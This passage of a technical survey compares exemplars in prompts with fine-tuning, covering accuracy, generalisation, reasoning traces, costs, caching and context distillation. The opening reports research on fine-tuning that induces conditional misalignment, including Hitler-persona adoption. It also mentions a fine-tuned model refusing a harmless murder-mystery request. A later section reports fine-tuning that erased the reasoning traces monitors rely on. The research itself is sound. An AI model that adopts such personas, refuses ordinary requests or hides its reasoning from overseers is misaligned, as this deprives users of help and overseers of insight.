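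Fine-tuning can be reversed exactly if the developer has kept the original parameters or can detach an adapter. Otherwise, more training may help. Wang and colleagues eliminated the measured misalignment in a model trained on insecure code by fine-tuning it on 200 harmless examples. But *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports that common remedies can leave misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. In the same paper, a single instruction greatly changed how often models trained to adopt Hitler's persona identified as Hitler. They did so in 31% of cases with no system prompt, in 69% when told to be funny in role-play, and never when told to adopt an unexpected character.

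Both methods therefore need tests of behaviour. For a set of exemplars, a developer can run the model with and without them and compare:

1. Answers to questions unrelated to the task, including follow-up questions.
2. Refusals of harmful requests, and of harmless requests that resemble them. The fine-tuned Llama 2 70B, for example, refused to suggest a twist for a murder mystery.
3. Accuracy when the correct option changes position or loses a distinctive mark.

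The developer should repeat these tests for each new model, since the same exemplars can affect different models very differently. Detecting rare failures requires large samples. To be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of answers are harmful, a developer needs roughly 300 independent answers, none of them harmful.

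## Comparing exemplars with fine-tuning on accuracy and generalisation

Developers who have a collection of solved problems can put some of them in the prompt or fine-tune on all of them. Studies have reached opposite conclusions about which works better, often because they compared models of different sizes. In the better-controlled studies, fine-tuning tends to be more accurate on new problems of the same kind once there are enough examples, while prompting tends to do better when examples are few or the model has to combine facts it has just received.

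### What a fair comparison needs

Suppose a large model scores 60% without help and 65% with exemplars, while a small model rises from 40% to 55% after fine-tuning. Exemplars produced the higher score and fine-tuning the larger gain, but neither figure shows what fine-tuning would have done for the large model. A fair comparison needs four things:

1. The same base model on both sides.
2. The same examples. If software retrieves exemplars from a collection, fine-tuning should use that whole collection.
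3. Tuned settings on both sides. Training depends on the learning rate (the size of each parameter change) and the number of passes through the data. Prompting depends on the choice, number and order of the exemplars.
4. Two tests. An in-distribution test uses new problems from the same source as the examples, and an out-of-distribution test uses problems that differ from them in a known way.

Fine-tuning a model too briefly can decide the result of a comparison. Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) point out in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* that one study favouring prompts trained its models for a single pass through the data, and another for only two to five.

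### Early comparisons

Comparisons between fine-tuning and exemplars can favour either method when the models are unequal. Liu, Tam and colleagues (2022), in *Few-Shot Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning is Better and Cheaper than In-Context Learning*, fine-tuned T0, an 11-billion-parameter model, on 20 to 70 examples per dataset. It averaged 72.4% on nine datasets, while GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and exemplars in its prompt, averaged 66.6%. But T0 scored 66.9% with neither exemplars nor further training, so fine-tuning added only 5.5 points. Adding exemplars to T0's prompt lowered its score. Fine-tuning therefore suited T0 better, but T0's developers had designed it to work without exemplars, so the result is little evidence of which method would suit GPT-3.

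*Selective Annotation Makes Language Models Better Few-Shot Learners* (2022) found the opposite, that carefully chosen exemplars beat fine-tuning on three tasks. Ghosh and colleagues note that the prompted models in that comparison were larger than the fine-tuned ones.

Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues (2023), in *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning*, removed this difference by using seven sizes of one model, OPT, and the same 16 examples for both fine-tuning and in-context learning. One task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The out-of-distribution test used pairs of sentences that share their words but not their meaning: "The dog chased the cat" does not imply "The cat chased the dog". A model that relies on shared words fails on them. The table gives fine-tuning's average lead on this test, in percentage points, after training on the RTE dataset.

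| Model with exemplars | Fine-tuned model | Fine-tuning's lead |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion parameters | 125 million | −11 |
| 30 billion | 30 billion | −2 |
| 13 billion | 13 billion | +11 |
| 6.7 billion | 6.7 billion | +12 |

Like earlier studies, the first row compares a large prompted model with a small fine-tuned one, and it suggests that exemplars generalise much better. When the models were the same size, fine-tuning did as well or better. In smaller models, the two methods differed by 3 points or less.

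The choice of checkpoint, a model saved during training, also mattered, because the one with the best in-distribution score often generalised poorly. When Mosbach and colleagues chose checkpoints by their out-of-distribution score instead, smaller fine-tuned models generalised well too, and 50 out-of-distribution test examples were enough to identify the good checkpoints. However, both methods were unstable. On a paraphrase task, only 10 of 70 fine-tuned models did better than always giving the most common answer.

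Some studies still compare models of very different sizes. In 2026, Alhazmi and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5-turbo with retrieved exemplars beat much smaller fine-tuned models at writing wrong options for multiple-choice questions. On a general-knowledge benchmark, the first option it wrote matched a human-written one 29.7% of the time, compared with 22.8% for the best fine-tuned model. GPT-3.5-turbo reached 25.9% without exemplars, so nearly half of its lead came from the choice of model.

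### Inferring new facts from invented ones

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested what a model can infer from information that is new to it. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the same material either in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. Most of the material was statements, not solved problems. To exclude anything from the model's earlier training, they invented people and replaced ordinary words with nonsense words.

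| Material | What the model had to infer | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Descriptions of fictional celebrities | The name, given the description | Nearly perfect with the prompt, near zero after fine-tuning |
| 100 comparisons, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon" | The reverse comparison | Prompt better by a smaller margin |
| 69 pairs of premises, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." | The conclusion | Prompt much better |
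| 2,200 short articles about 110 invented categories | Answers to reworded questions | Prompt somewhat better |
| The same articles | Reversals and chains of two facts | Prompt clearly better |
| The same articles | Properties of a category mentioned in only one fact | Almost no difference |
| Examples of an invented algebraic procedure | The result for a new combination of expressions | Prompt better with few examples, while fine-tuning improved with more |

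The training loss explains why fine-tuning generalises poorly to reversals. When a training text gives a name and then a description, training raises the probability of the description given the name, but does not directly raise the probability of the name given the description. With the text in the prompt, attention can connect a question to the relevant sentence whether the question gives the name or the description.

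The near-zero score on celebrities is well below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Some other celebrities' names had followed their descriptions in training, and the fine-tuned model always favoured those names, even when they were wrong. The score therefore reflects a learned bias towards certain names as well as a failure to reverse the facts. In the articles about categories, where related facts supported one another, fine-tuning alone did produce some correct reversals.

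Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense considerably reduced accuracy with the prompt. With the smaller Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, fine-tuning beat the prompt on some tests, including those that required chaining two facts. The advantage of prompts thus depends on how well a model uses a long context.

### Adding the model's inferences to the training data

The same study found a way to give fine-tuning some of the prompt's advantage. Before training, Lampinen and colleagues had a model write out what follows from the material:

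1. For each sentence, the model wrote rephrasings and reversals. From "femp are more dangerous than glon", it could write "glon are less dangerous than femp".
2. For each document, the model received the other documents as well and wrote down conclusions that connected them.
3. The researchers fine-tuned on the original material and the new sentences together.

After this training, the model did about as well on the celebrities as it did with the prompt, and better on many other tests. Even its answers to reworded questions improved. The inferences stated the material's implications in a form the model could learn through ordinary training, without adding outside facts.

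The method worked less well for the invented algebra. One of its rules turns 2ˣ into x², another turns sin(x) into "meep(x)", and a third turns u × v into v × u plus the product of the two transformed parts. So 2ˣ × sin(x) becomes sin(x) × 2ˣ + x² × meep(x). With eight training examples, naming the types of expression in a sentence before each answer helped. Putting the sentence after the answer did not help as much, and neither did using sentences written by a language model. The sentences that helped probably worked like a short reasoning trace at test time rather than improving what the model had stored.

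This study meets most of the conditions for a fair comparison, but it covers one family of models and a narrow range of training settings. For the largest datasets, the prompt contained only an eighth of the documents, because the model performed worse with longer prompts. In the tests of facts, the researchers scored each option by its probability, so the model could not write anything before answering. A reasoning model might get some reversals right after fine-tuning by first writing out the facts it was trained on.

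### Learning a formal language

To compare the two methods on pure pattern learning, Ghosh and colleagues used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by exact rules. One language has three kinds of basic block: 9 8 7 or 8 7, 6 5 or 6 4 5, and 3 1 or 1 2 3. Higher rules determine the order of the blocks. The language allows the sequence 6 5 8 7 3 1 but not 6 5 8 7 3 2.

Each model received between 1 and 1,024 strings without instructions, either as training data or, as far as its context allowed, in the prompt. The researchers compared the model's loss on new valid strings with its loss on strings that contained one random error. Their score is the probability that a valid string has a lower loss than an invalid one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Loss on valid strings alone would have been misleading, because loss also fell on strings that were almost valid.

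The design permits a fair comparison. No model can have seen the languages in pretraining, and a grammar determines exactly which strings are valid. Both methods use the same strings, and the comparison uses the best of 50 passes for fine-tuning and the best number of repetitions for prompts. It covers 18 open models from six families, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters.

For most models, fine-tuning gave higher scores than prompting on new strings from the same language. Every model scored above 0.99 after enough training, for instance on 512 strings. With up to 32 strings in the prompt, average scores ranged from 0.59 for the Llama 3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. Three models of about 7 billion parameters scored nearly as high with prompting as with fine-tuning. Prompting results also depended more on which symbols the strings used, and were worst with tokens that were rare in the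 model's pretraining data. How well a model learns from its prompt thus seems to depend on its earlier training, and developers can train that ability directly.

For the out-of-distribution test, the researchers changed between one and five rules of the language. The two methods performed about equally, in large part because neither did well on any but the nearest language. The test measures how far knowledge of the unchanged rules carries over. This differs from what people usually want from generalisation, since mastering the original language gives a model no basis for predicting the new rules. The test also doesn't show whether a method learned on easy problems extends to harder ones.

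The study cannot settle the question for natural reasoning because its strings have no meaning, there are no problems to solve, and the models write no reasoning traces. The researchers also used a fixed learning rate for each model family and did not test adapters or instruction-tuned models. When they repeated the comparison on MNLI, an English dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, fine-tuning did better both in and out of distribution. However, they suspect that some models had already been trained on MNLI, and the dataset's out-of-distribution texts differ only in genre.

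### Training on reasoning traces

In early 2025, two projects showed that fine-tuning on a small set of reasoning traces can change how a model reasons. *Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Lean Language Models* (Chan, Nanni and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on only 1,000 traces for s1. The traces came first from a Gemini model and later from DeepSeek-R1. The other project, LIMO, used about 800. Both projects selected their traces carefully, much as developers select exemplars, but they compared their models mainly with other trained models, not with models given the same traces in a prompt.

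Models perform better when trained on reasoning traces than on answers alone. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) compares the two on a task where a model must answer from conflicting documents, or refuse when it should not answer. With only a minimal prompt at test time, training on traces raised answer quality by 11.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 16.8 points for Qwen2.5 7B, relative to training on answers. The share of refusals that were justified rose by about 19 points in both models. The runs with traces had 3–6% more source examples, which is unlikely to explain gaps of this size. Exemplars with traces also outperformed answer-only exemplars in prompts in 2022.

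A reasoning trace that is useful for training may still be a poor exemplar. DeepSeek trained its small distilled models on 800,000 samples, and they became strong reasoners. When other researchers put one to three of R1's traces into the same models' prompts, accuracy fell. Training on many examples can average out the peculiarities of individual traces, but a model may copy those peculiarities from a trace in its prompt.

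The best source of traces may also differ between prompting and fine-tuning. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) trained four base models on traces from either DeepSeek-R1 or GPT-OSS-120B, and all four did better with GPT-OSS-120B's. But in the retrieval experiments with Gemini-2.5-Flash, traces from GPT-OSS-120B lowered accuracy on AIME, while traces from two other models raised it. Those experiments did not include traces from R1, so they do not show that the ranking of R1 and GPT-OSS-120B reverses in prompting.

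*Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models* (2025) comes closest to a direct comparison of training and prompting with the same reasoning traces. It used traces for questions from two medical examinations as retrieved exemplars, and fine-tuned on 34,293 of them in English, Italian and Spanish. Supplying relevant traces in the prompt worked better than fine-tuning, and combining the two worked best overall. According to the paper, fine-tuning should generalise better to questions for which retrieval finds no close match.

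Medical traces contain facts as well as methods, so retrieval may have helped mainly by supplying the right fact. In Wu and colleagues' mathematics, science and programming tests, retrieved procedures barely helped a model that had apparently been trained on the same collection. Combining retrieval with fine-tuning may therefore help more when questions depend on details that the model does not reliably retain from training.

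### A skill bank against reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs many attempts at each task, so a frozen model that learns through its prompt might improve sooner. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (Chandra, Dhanuka and colleagues, 2026) tested this with physics puzzles in which an agent places a ball so that the simulated scene reaches a goal. The agent can run trial simulations. After each batch of puzzles, a language model compares the successful and failed attempts and updates a "skill bank", a limited list of written strategies and common mistakes. The agent's next prompts include entries from this bank.

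The researchers compared the skill bank with GRPO on Qwen2.5 3B, using the same 50 training puzzles. The table gives success rates in per cent after the same number of interactions with the simulator.

| Puzzle | Skill bank | GRPO | Interactions GRPO needed to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Down to Earth | 23.3 | 20 | 3.2 times as many |
| Two Body Problem | 12.0 | 6 | 1.5 times as many |

The skill bank did slightly better on both puzzles, but success rates were low, and two puzzles with one small model are little evidence. GRPO also caught up with further training, which fits the earlier result that reinforcement learning improved models of similar size far more than written lessons did on competition mathematics. The comparison suggests that prompts have an advantage when attempts are scarce, for example when each one requires a slow simulation or physical experiment.

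### What fine-tuning can damage

Training on one task can change parameters that other tasks depend on, which researchers call forgetting. Exemplars avoid this because they leave the parameters unchanged.

Small models can be fragile even when trained on good reasoning traces. *Ministral 3* (2026) reports that plain supervised training on short and long traces left a 3-billion-parameter model brittle and wordy, with repetitive answers that sometimes never ended. Training the model to match a larger model's probabilities for each token, instead of only its text, reduced the problem.

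Twist, Yannakoudakis and Zhang (2026) found in *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* that fine-tuning can make reasoning models produce valid reasoning traces less often, a loss that accuracy scores can hide. A valid trace is complete, non-empty and separate from the answer. They fine-tuned four small reasoning models on chemistry questions whose answers contained an explanation but no separate reasoning trace. The table gives the percentage of valid traces for each model after training with its default data format.

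| Model | Chemistry | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-R1-8B, distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 0 | 58 |
| Nemotron-7B | 0 | about 100 |
| Olmo-3-7B | about 60 | 45 |

On chemistry, the accuracy of Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B rose to between 50% and 57% as their traces disappeared. A developer who checked only accuracy would have seen an improvement. The models may still have reasoned in writing, because the training answers included explanations, but anyone monitoring them through their separate traces would have had nothing to read.

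On GSM8K, the loss of traces probably also reduced accuracy. Qwen3-8B scored 80% overall after training and 98% on the problems for which it wrote a valid trace. Since 60% of its answers had such a trace, about 53% of the others must have been correct. The model could still reason well when it wrote a trace, but it wrote one less often. The problems without valid traces may have been harder, so the missing traces might not account for the whole gap.

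Inserting an empty reasoning block before each answer in the training data had a large effect, but whether it helped depended on the model. Llama-R1-8B produced valid traces for 100% of GSM8K problems after training with the block and 58% after training without it. Qwen3-8B did better without the block.

Twist and colleagues also tried leaving the empty block out of the training loss, so the model still received the block but was no longer trained to produce it. This preserved most GSM8K traces in Qwen3-8B and Nemotron-7B, and many more of their chemistry traces than ordinary training did. Adding traces written by GPT-5-mini to the training data worked very well for Llama-R1-8B but badly for Olmo-3-7B, which then produced valid traces for only 22% of GSM8K problems. The experiments used adapters, two training runs per setting and 256 test problems per benchmark, so the exact percentages are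 uncertain.

### Eliciting an ability and teaching one

Exemplars and fine-tuning can each improve a model by eliciting an ability it already has but does not use, or by teaching it something it lacks. Either effect can produce the same rise in accuracy.

When a very small intervention improves a model's accuracy, that is evidence that it elicits ability the model already has. The sentence "Let's think step by step" and the 1,000 traces of s1 each cover only a small part of what a model needs to solve competition problems. Morris and colleagues trained just 13 parameters and got about two-thirds of the gain from training all of them. The remaining third could be new ability, or existing ability that takes more parameters to elicit.

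Reinforcement learning also has to start with problems the model can sometimes solve, since a model trained with GRPO learns nothing from problems it always fails. Progress on easier problems can then help the model solve harder ones, so the method is not permanently limited to the model's existing abilities.

Tests on invented material give better evidence that a method has taught the model something. Gemini scored close to chance on invented facts before it was given them. Prompting and fine-tuning both raised some of these scores, so both can add information. The invented algebra test shows that both can also add a short procedure, and that prompting needs fewer examples to do so. With more examples, the score from prompting stayed almost the same, while the score from fine-tuning kept improving.

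In practice, the two effects often occur together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never solved the hardest puzzles of Chandra and colleagues without interaction. On one catapult puzzle, it succeeded 11% of the time when it could run simulations and 82.7% when it also had the skill bank. One skill gives the drop height that produces the longest throw, a fact about this simulator that no model could have recalled. Another is to test the midpoint between two failed positions, a standard technique that Claude surely knew. On a different puzzle, replacing the skills with equally long ones for the wrong puzzle cut success from 50.0% to 9.3%, slightly below the 12.0% without a bank. The benefit therefore came from relevant content and not just from a longer prompt.

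A developer can check whether the model already has an ability by giving it many attempts without exemplars. If the model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has an 87% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The developer should check the reasoning in any successful attempt, because a multiple-choice answer can be right by luck. Repeated failure is weaker evidence, because the ability may appear only with a different prompt.

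## Counting the cost of longer prompts against training

When exemplars and fine-tuning are both accurate enough for a task, the cheaper choice depends mainly on the number of queries. Exemplars cost little to set up but add tokens to every query, whereas fine-tuning has a larger one-time cost and makes every later prompt shorter.

### The break-even point

Let T be the cost of training, E the number of exemplar tokens in each prompt, and p the price of one input token. If the provider charges the same for the original and the fine-tuned model, training pays for itself after N queries, where

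N = T / (E × p)

Suppose a prompt contains four traces of 5,000 tokens each and input costs $1 per million tokens. The traces then add $0.02 to each query, so $1,000 of training that makes them unnecessary recovers its cost after 50,000 queries. If the provider charges a tenth as much for text it has recently processed, the traces add only $0.002 per query, and recovering the cost takes 500,000 queries.

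A fuller calculation includes hosting, the length of the answers and the time until the developer has to train again. Let a be the whole cost of a query with exemplars, b the whole cost of a query to the fine-tuned model, H any monthly fee for hosting that model, and M the number of months it stays in use. Training saves money when the number of queries per month exceeds

Q = (H + T/M) / (a − b)

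If b is at least as large as a, training is never worthwhile on cost alone. In the example, if the trained model lasts six months and has no hosting fee, Q is about 8,300 without the discount on repeated text. A dedicated server at $2 an hour, charged on top of the tokens, adds $1,460 a month and raises Q to about 81,000. Applying the discount as well raises Q to about 813,000.

Some services don't charge the hosting fee. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026), customers can use their fine-tuned versions of Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b on demand, which normally means they pay only for tokens.

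M depends partly on the provider. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, the company gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and fine-tuned versions stop working when their base model does. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 nano in April 2025 and scheduled its fine-tuned versions to shut down in October 2026. A customer who fine-tuned the model in April 2026 would get about six months' use from the result. Exemplars also need retesting on a new model, but the developer can keep the text.

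### Prefix caching

The discount on repeated text comes from prefix caching. The keys and values that attention uses for each token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so two prompts that start with the same tokens have identical keys and values up to the first token that differs. Software can store them after one query and reuse them in the next.

The stored values for a fixed set of exemplars can be reused if the exemplars come before the new problem. Putting the problem first, or even a date or a user's name, would change the values computed for everything after it, so the stored ones would no longer apply.

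Retrieved traces usually change from query to query, so little beyond the opening instruction can be reused. Each trace's keys and values also depend on the traces before it, so storing them separately does not solve the problem. A developer can still reuse a large fixed set of exemplars by putting it before a few retrieved ones, as Golchin and colleagues do. Blocking attention between groups of exemplars would also allow software to store each group separately, and it did little harm in Bertsch and colleagues' labelling tasks.

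Anthropic's *Pricing* lists the price of caching a prefix as 1.25 times the normal input price for five minutes and twice the normal input price for an hour. The five-minute option pays for itself after one reuse and the one-hour option after two. If queries arrive more than an hour apart, the prefix expires before each one, and caching makes the prompt more expensive.

### Current prices

The next table shows what 20,000 tokens of exemplars cost at standard prices from Anthropic, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform*. The cached figures exclude the cost of storing the prefix. Gemini 3.8 Flash is half price until the end of 2026, but the table uses the price that takes effect in January 2027.

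| Model | Input, per million tokens | Cached input, per million | 20,000 tokens, uncached | 20,000 tokens, cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $0.16 | $0.004 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $0.16 | $0.008 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $0.08 | $0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2.00 | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.002 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $1.50 | $0.15 | $0.03 | $0.003 |
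| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.002 | $0.0002 |

On the most expensive models, the discount is now much larger than the tenfold one in the example. On Fable 5.2, four fixed traces cost a fortieth as much as four that change with every query. Shorter traces can close most of this gap. Three traces rewritten as structured steps, at about 240 words each, come to roughly 1,000 tokens, which cost $0.008 on Fable 5.2 without caching.

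Of the models in the table, customers can fine-tune only Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google charges $10 per million training tokens for each pass through the data. On the global service, a query to the tuned model costs the same as one to the original. Three passes over 1,000 traces of 5,000 tokens make 15 million training tokens, or $150. Leaving the exemplars out of the prompt recovers that cost after 5,000 queries if they would have been uncached and 50,000 if they would have been cached. Google also charges for storing a prefix that the developer chooses to cache, but for these exemplars the fee is $0.02 an hour, less than the $0.027 that caching saves on a single query.

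The $150 covers only the training. If Gemini 4 Argon wrote the 1,000 traces, its output would cost another $100, and more if some attempts failed. The time people spend preparing the data and testing the result could easily cost more than both. Reinforcement learning can cost much more. ReTool's training cost about $10,000, compared with $18 for Training-Free GRPO's written lessons.

### Answer length can matter more than prompt length

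Output tokens cost five times as much as uncached input on every model in the table. On Fable 5.2, 20,000 cached tokens cost the same as 100 output tokens. Reasoning models often write thousands of tokens per answer, so even a small change in output length can outweigh the cost of the exemplars.

Exemplars sometimes shorten the reasoning. Qwen3-14B wrote 24% fewer tokens on geometry as its prompt grew to 128 traces, and *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* reports that retrieved traces lowered the cost per query by up to 15%. If a model normally writes 10,000 tokens at Gemini 3.8 Flash's price of $7.50 per million, a 24% reduction would save $0.018, six times the cost of the cached exemplars.

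Fine-tuning can shorten answers even more. Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini 2.5 models recommends turning thinking off or setting it as low as possible, because supervised training omits the thinking process. Removing 8,000 tokens of reasoning would save $0.06 per query on Gemini 3.8 Flash, twice the cost of the uncached exemplars. On hard problems, the saving might not be worth the loss of accuracy, since Twist and colleagues found that fine-tuned models were less accurate on GSM8K when they stopped writing valid traces.

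A higher price for the tuned model can cancel the saving from a shorter prompt. Outside its global service, Google charges 1.5 times the base price for a tuned Gemini 3.5 Flash, which raises the price of output from $9.90 to $14.85 per million tokens. For an answer of 8,000 tokens, this adds almost $0.04 per query, while 20,000 uncached exemplar tokens cost $0.033. The tuned model is more expensive for answers longer than about 6,700 tokens, regardless of the number of queries, unless tuning shortens the answers.

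### Which models customers can fine-tune

Developers mostly cannot fine-tune the strongest models, so they have to rely on prompts. OpenAI closed its fine-tuning service to new customers in May 2026, and active customers cannot start new training after January 6, 2027. It lists training prices only for GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and it is retiring both. Anthropic does not offer fine-tuning through its API, though it invites interested customers to ask. AWS lists Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, among the models its customers can fine-tune. Google offers training for several Gemini models up to 3.8 Flash but lists none of the Gemini 4 models.

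Developers who want to train a model themselves therefore usually choose an open one. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5 72B among the models that customers can now train without managing servers. Google charges $6.72 per million training tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and $6.57 for Qwen3 32B.

Managed services may also limit the length of training examples. Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* lists a maximum of 8,192 tokens for Llama 3.3 70B and 2,048 for Llama 4 Scout. The traces that Wang and colleagues retrieved for AIME averaged 6,142 tokens, so a trace of that length would fit within the first limit but not the second. A developer whose traces exceed the limit would have to shorten them or run the training without the managed service.

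In practice, developers often choose between prompting a strong model with exemplars and fine-tuning a weaker one. If both models write 8,000 tokens per answer, Gemini 4 Argon with cached exemplars costs about $0.164 per query and a fine-tuned Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.06, so fine-tuning recovers its $150 training cost after about 1,400 queries. But only $0.004 of the difference per query comes from the exemplars, and the rest comes from the higher price of the stronger model's output. The developer has to decide whether that model's extra accuracy is worth about 10 cents a query.

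### Memory and delay

Developers who run a model on their own hardware pay for long prompts in memory and time. The stored keys and values, called the key-value cache, take up

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The factor of 2 is there because each head stores both a key and a value. Llama 3.3 70B has 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, with 128 numbers in each vector. At 2 bytes per number, that makes

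2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes per token

The cache for 20,000 tokens of exemplars takes about 6.6 GB, although the text is only about 80 kilobytes. Storing each number in one byte would halve the cache. The model has 64 query heads, but groups of eight share the same keys and values. Without that sharing, the cache would take about 52 GB.

The model's parameters take up 140 GB at the same precision. If 20 users each receive different retrieved traces, the caches for those traces take up another 131 GB, whereas a fixed set of exemplars needs one shared 6.6 GB cache. A fine-tuned model needs no cache for exemplars, and a low-rank adapter adds little memory.

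A long prompt delays the start of the answer. Processing a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, so a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 2.8 × 10¹⁵ operations for 20,000 tokens, plus about a fifth more for attention. Hardware that sustains 10¹⁵ operations per second would take a little over three seconds. Prefix caching avoids nearly all of this delay when the exemplars are fixed, but retrieved traces add it to every query.

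The exemplars also slow down each output token, because the hardware has to read their cache again every time. For a single user, the 6.6 GB cache adds only about 5% to the 140 GB of parameters that the hardware reads anyway. A busy server can read the parameters once for a group of users, but it has to read each user's cache separately. With 20 users who each have different traces, the caches nearly double the total amount of data read.

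### Choosing between them

The table is a guide to which option to try first. Its thresholds are based on Gemini 3.8 Flash's prices from January 2027, 20,000 tokens of exemplars, answers of equal length and $1,500 for each round of training, including staff time. If the trained model lasts a year, training costs less than uncached exemplars above about 4,000 queries a month, and less than cached exemplars above about 40,000. If the task changes every month, the threshold for cached exemplars rises to 500,000. Developers with other prices should recalculate Q, and should test the accuracy of both options before comparing their costs.

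| Queries per month | How often the task changes | Can the developer train the model? | Solved problems available | What to try first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any number | Any | No | Fewer than 1,000 | A fixed, cached set of exemplars |
| Any number | Any | No | 1,000 or more | A fixed, cached set, compared with short retrieved traces |
| Under 4,000 | Any | Yes | Any number | Exemplars, fixed or retrieved |
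| 4,000 to 500,000 | Every month | Yes | Any number | Cached exemplars or written strategies |
| 4,000 to 40,000 | Once a year or less | Yes | 1,000 or more | Cached exemplars if a fixed set works well enough, otherwise fine-tuning |
| Over 40,000 | Once a year or less | Yes | Fewer than 1,000 | Cached exemplars, while collecting checked solutions for training |
| Over 40,000 | Once a year or less | Yes | 1,000 or more | Fine-tuning |

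## Training a prompt's effect into the weights

Developers can combine prompting and training. If a set of exemplars works well, they can train the model to behave as if the exemplars were in its prompt, then leave the exemplars out. This is worthwhile if there are enough queries. Developers can also train a model to learn more from exemplars, or train a small module that supplies extra input to a frozen model.

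### Context distillation

Context distillation uses two copies of one model. The teacher receives the exemplars D and a problem x, and the student receives only x. The teacher's parameters stay fixed, while training adjusts the student's parameters θ to minimise

L(θ) = KL(p₀(y | x, D) ‖ p_θ(y | x)), averaged over many problems x

Here p₀ is the original model. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another:

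KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) log(P(y) / Q(y)), summed over every possible y

The divergence is zero only if P and Q are identical. It is asymmetric, so swapping teacher and student gives a different objective. Suppose a model can begin its answer to the cafeteria problem with one of three tokens. "The" and "They" each open a worked solution, and "27" is the wrong answer.

| | "The" | "They" | "27" | KL(teacher ‖ student) | KL(student ‖ teacher) |
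|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher, with exemplars | 0.495 | 0.495 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Student A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| Student B | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.55 | 0.38 |

For Student A, KL(teacher ‖ student) is 2 × 0.495 × log(0.495/0.40) + 0.01 × log(0.01/0.20) = 0.18. This direction, called forward KL, mainly penalises a student for giving low probability to outputs that are likely under the teacher. It favours Student A, which keeps both good openings but gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. Reverse KL, in the last column, mainly penalises a student for giving high probability to outputs that are unlikely under the teacher, and it favours Student B. The choice between the two directions matters only when the student cannot match the teacher exactly.

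Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this distillation method with a prompt of 14 conversations between a person and a helpful assistant. They explain that fine-tuning on the prompt itself would not have the same effect. A model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next, but fine-tuning a model on that list does not make it start its next text with 64. Distillation preserved most of the prompt's effect. Crowdworkers preferred the model with the full prompt to the distilled model about 53% of the time.

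In *Learning by Distilling Context*, Snell, Klein and Zhong (2022) extended the method to task instructions, exemplars and reasoning traces. On ten tasks, distilling the instructions raised the student's score for word overlap with the correct answers from 9.0 to 34.7. The teacher, whose prompts were about 11 times as long, scored 43.4. To distil traces, they let the teacher reason in writing but trained the student only on the final answers, so it learned to do eight-digit additions without writing out the steps. They could also distil several sets of exemplars that together would not have fitted into one prompt.

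### Training on the student's own answers

In these early versions, the student trained on text it had not written, so when it later wrote its own answers, an early mistake could lead to a partial solution unlike anything in its training. In newer "on-policy" methods, the student writes the answers during training and the teacher only supplies probabilities for each next token.

Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, used context distillation to train written strategies into a model's weights. Qwen3-8B generated lessons from its own solutions to mathematics problems, and the researchers picked the list that worked best on validation problems. Accuracy on 1,000 test problems was 75.0% without the lessons, 79.0% with them in the prompt, 79.5% after distillation on the teacher's texts and 80.9% after on-policy distillation. Both distilled models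 kept the full benefit of the lessons. The advantage of on-policy distillation was small here but appeared in nearly every comparison in the paper.

Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, gave the teacher a different expert solution for each training problem. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), has four steps:

1. The student reads a problem and writes an answer.
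2. The teacher reads the same problem, an expert's solution to it, and a request for a response of its own. At each position in the student's answer, it computes probabilities for the next token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.
4. The teacher's parameters move slightly towards the student's, so the teacher improves too.

The expert's solution differs from an ordinary exemplar because it solves the same problem the model is given, so a user with a new problem would not have one. But it makes the teacher very accurate. On a task of choosing the right software tool, Qwen2.5 7B was correct 42% of the time without the solutions and 100% with them. The theory behind SDFT uses reverse KL, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that forward KL worked better in practice.

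The table compares SDFT with ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the same solutions, again with Qwen2.5 7B. All figures are percentages. The older benchmarks test general knowledge, reasoning, programming and instruction following. The model averaged 65.5% on them before training.

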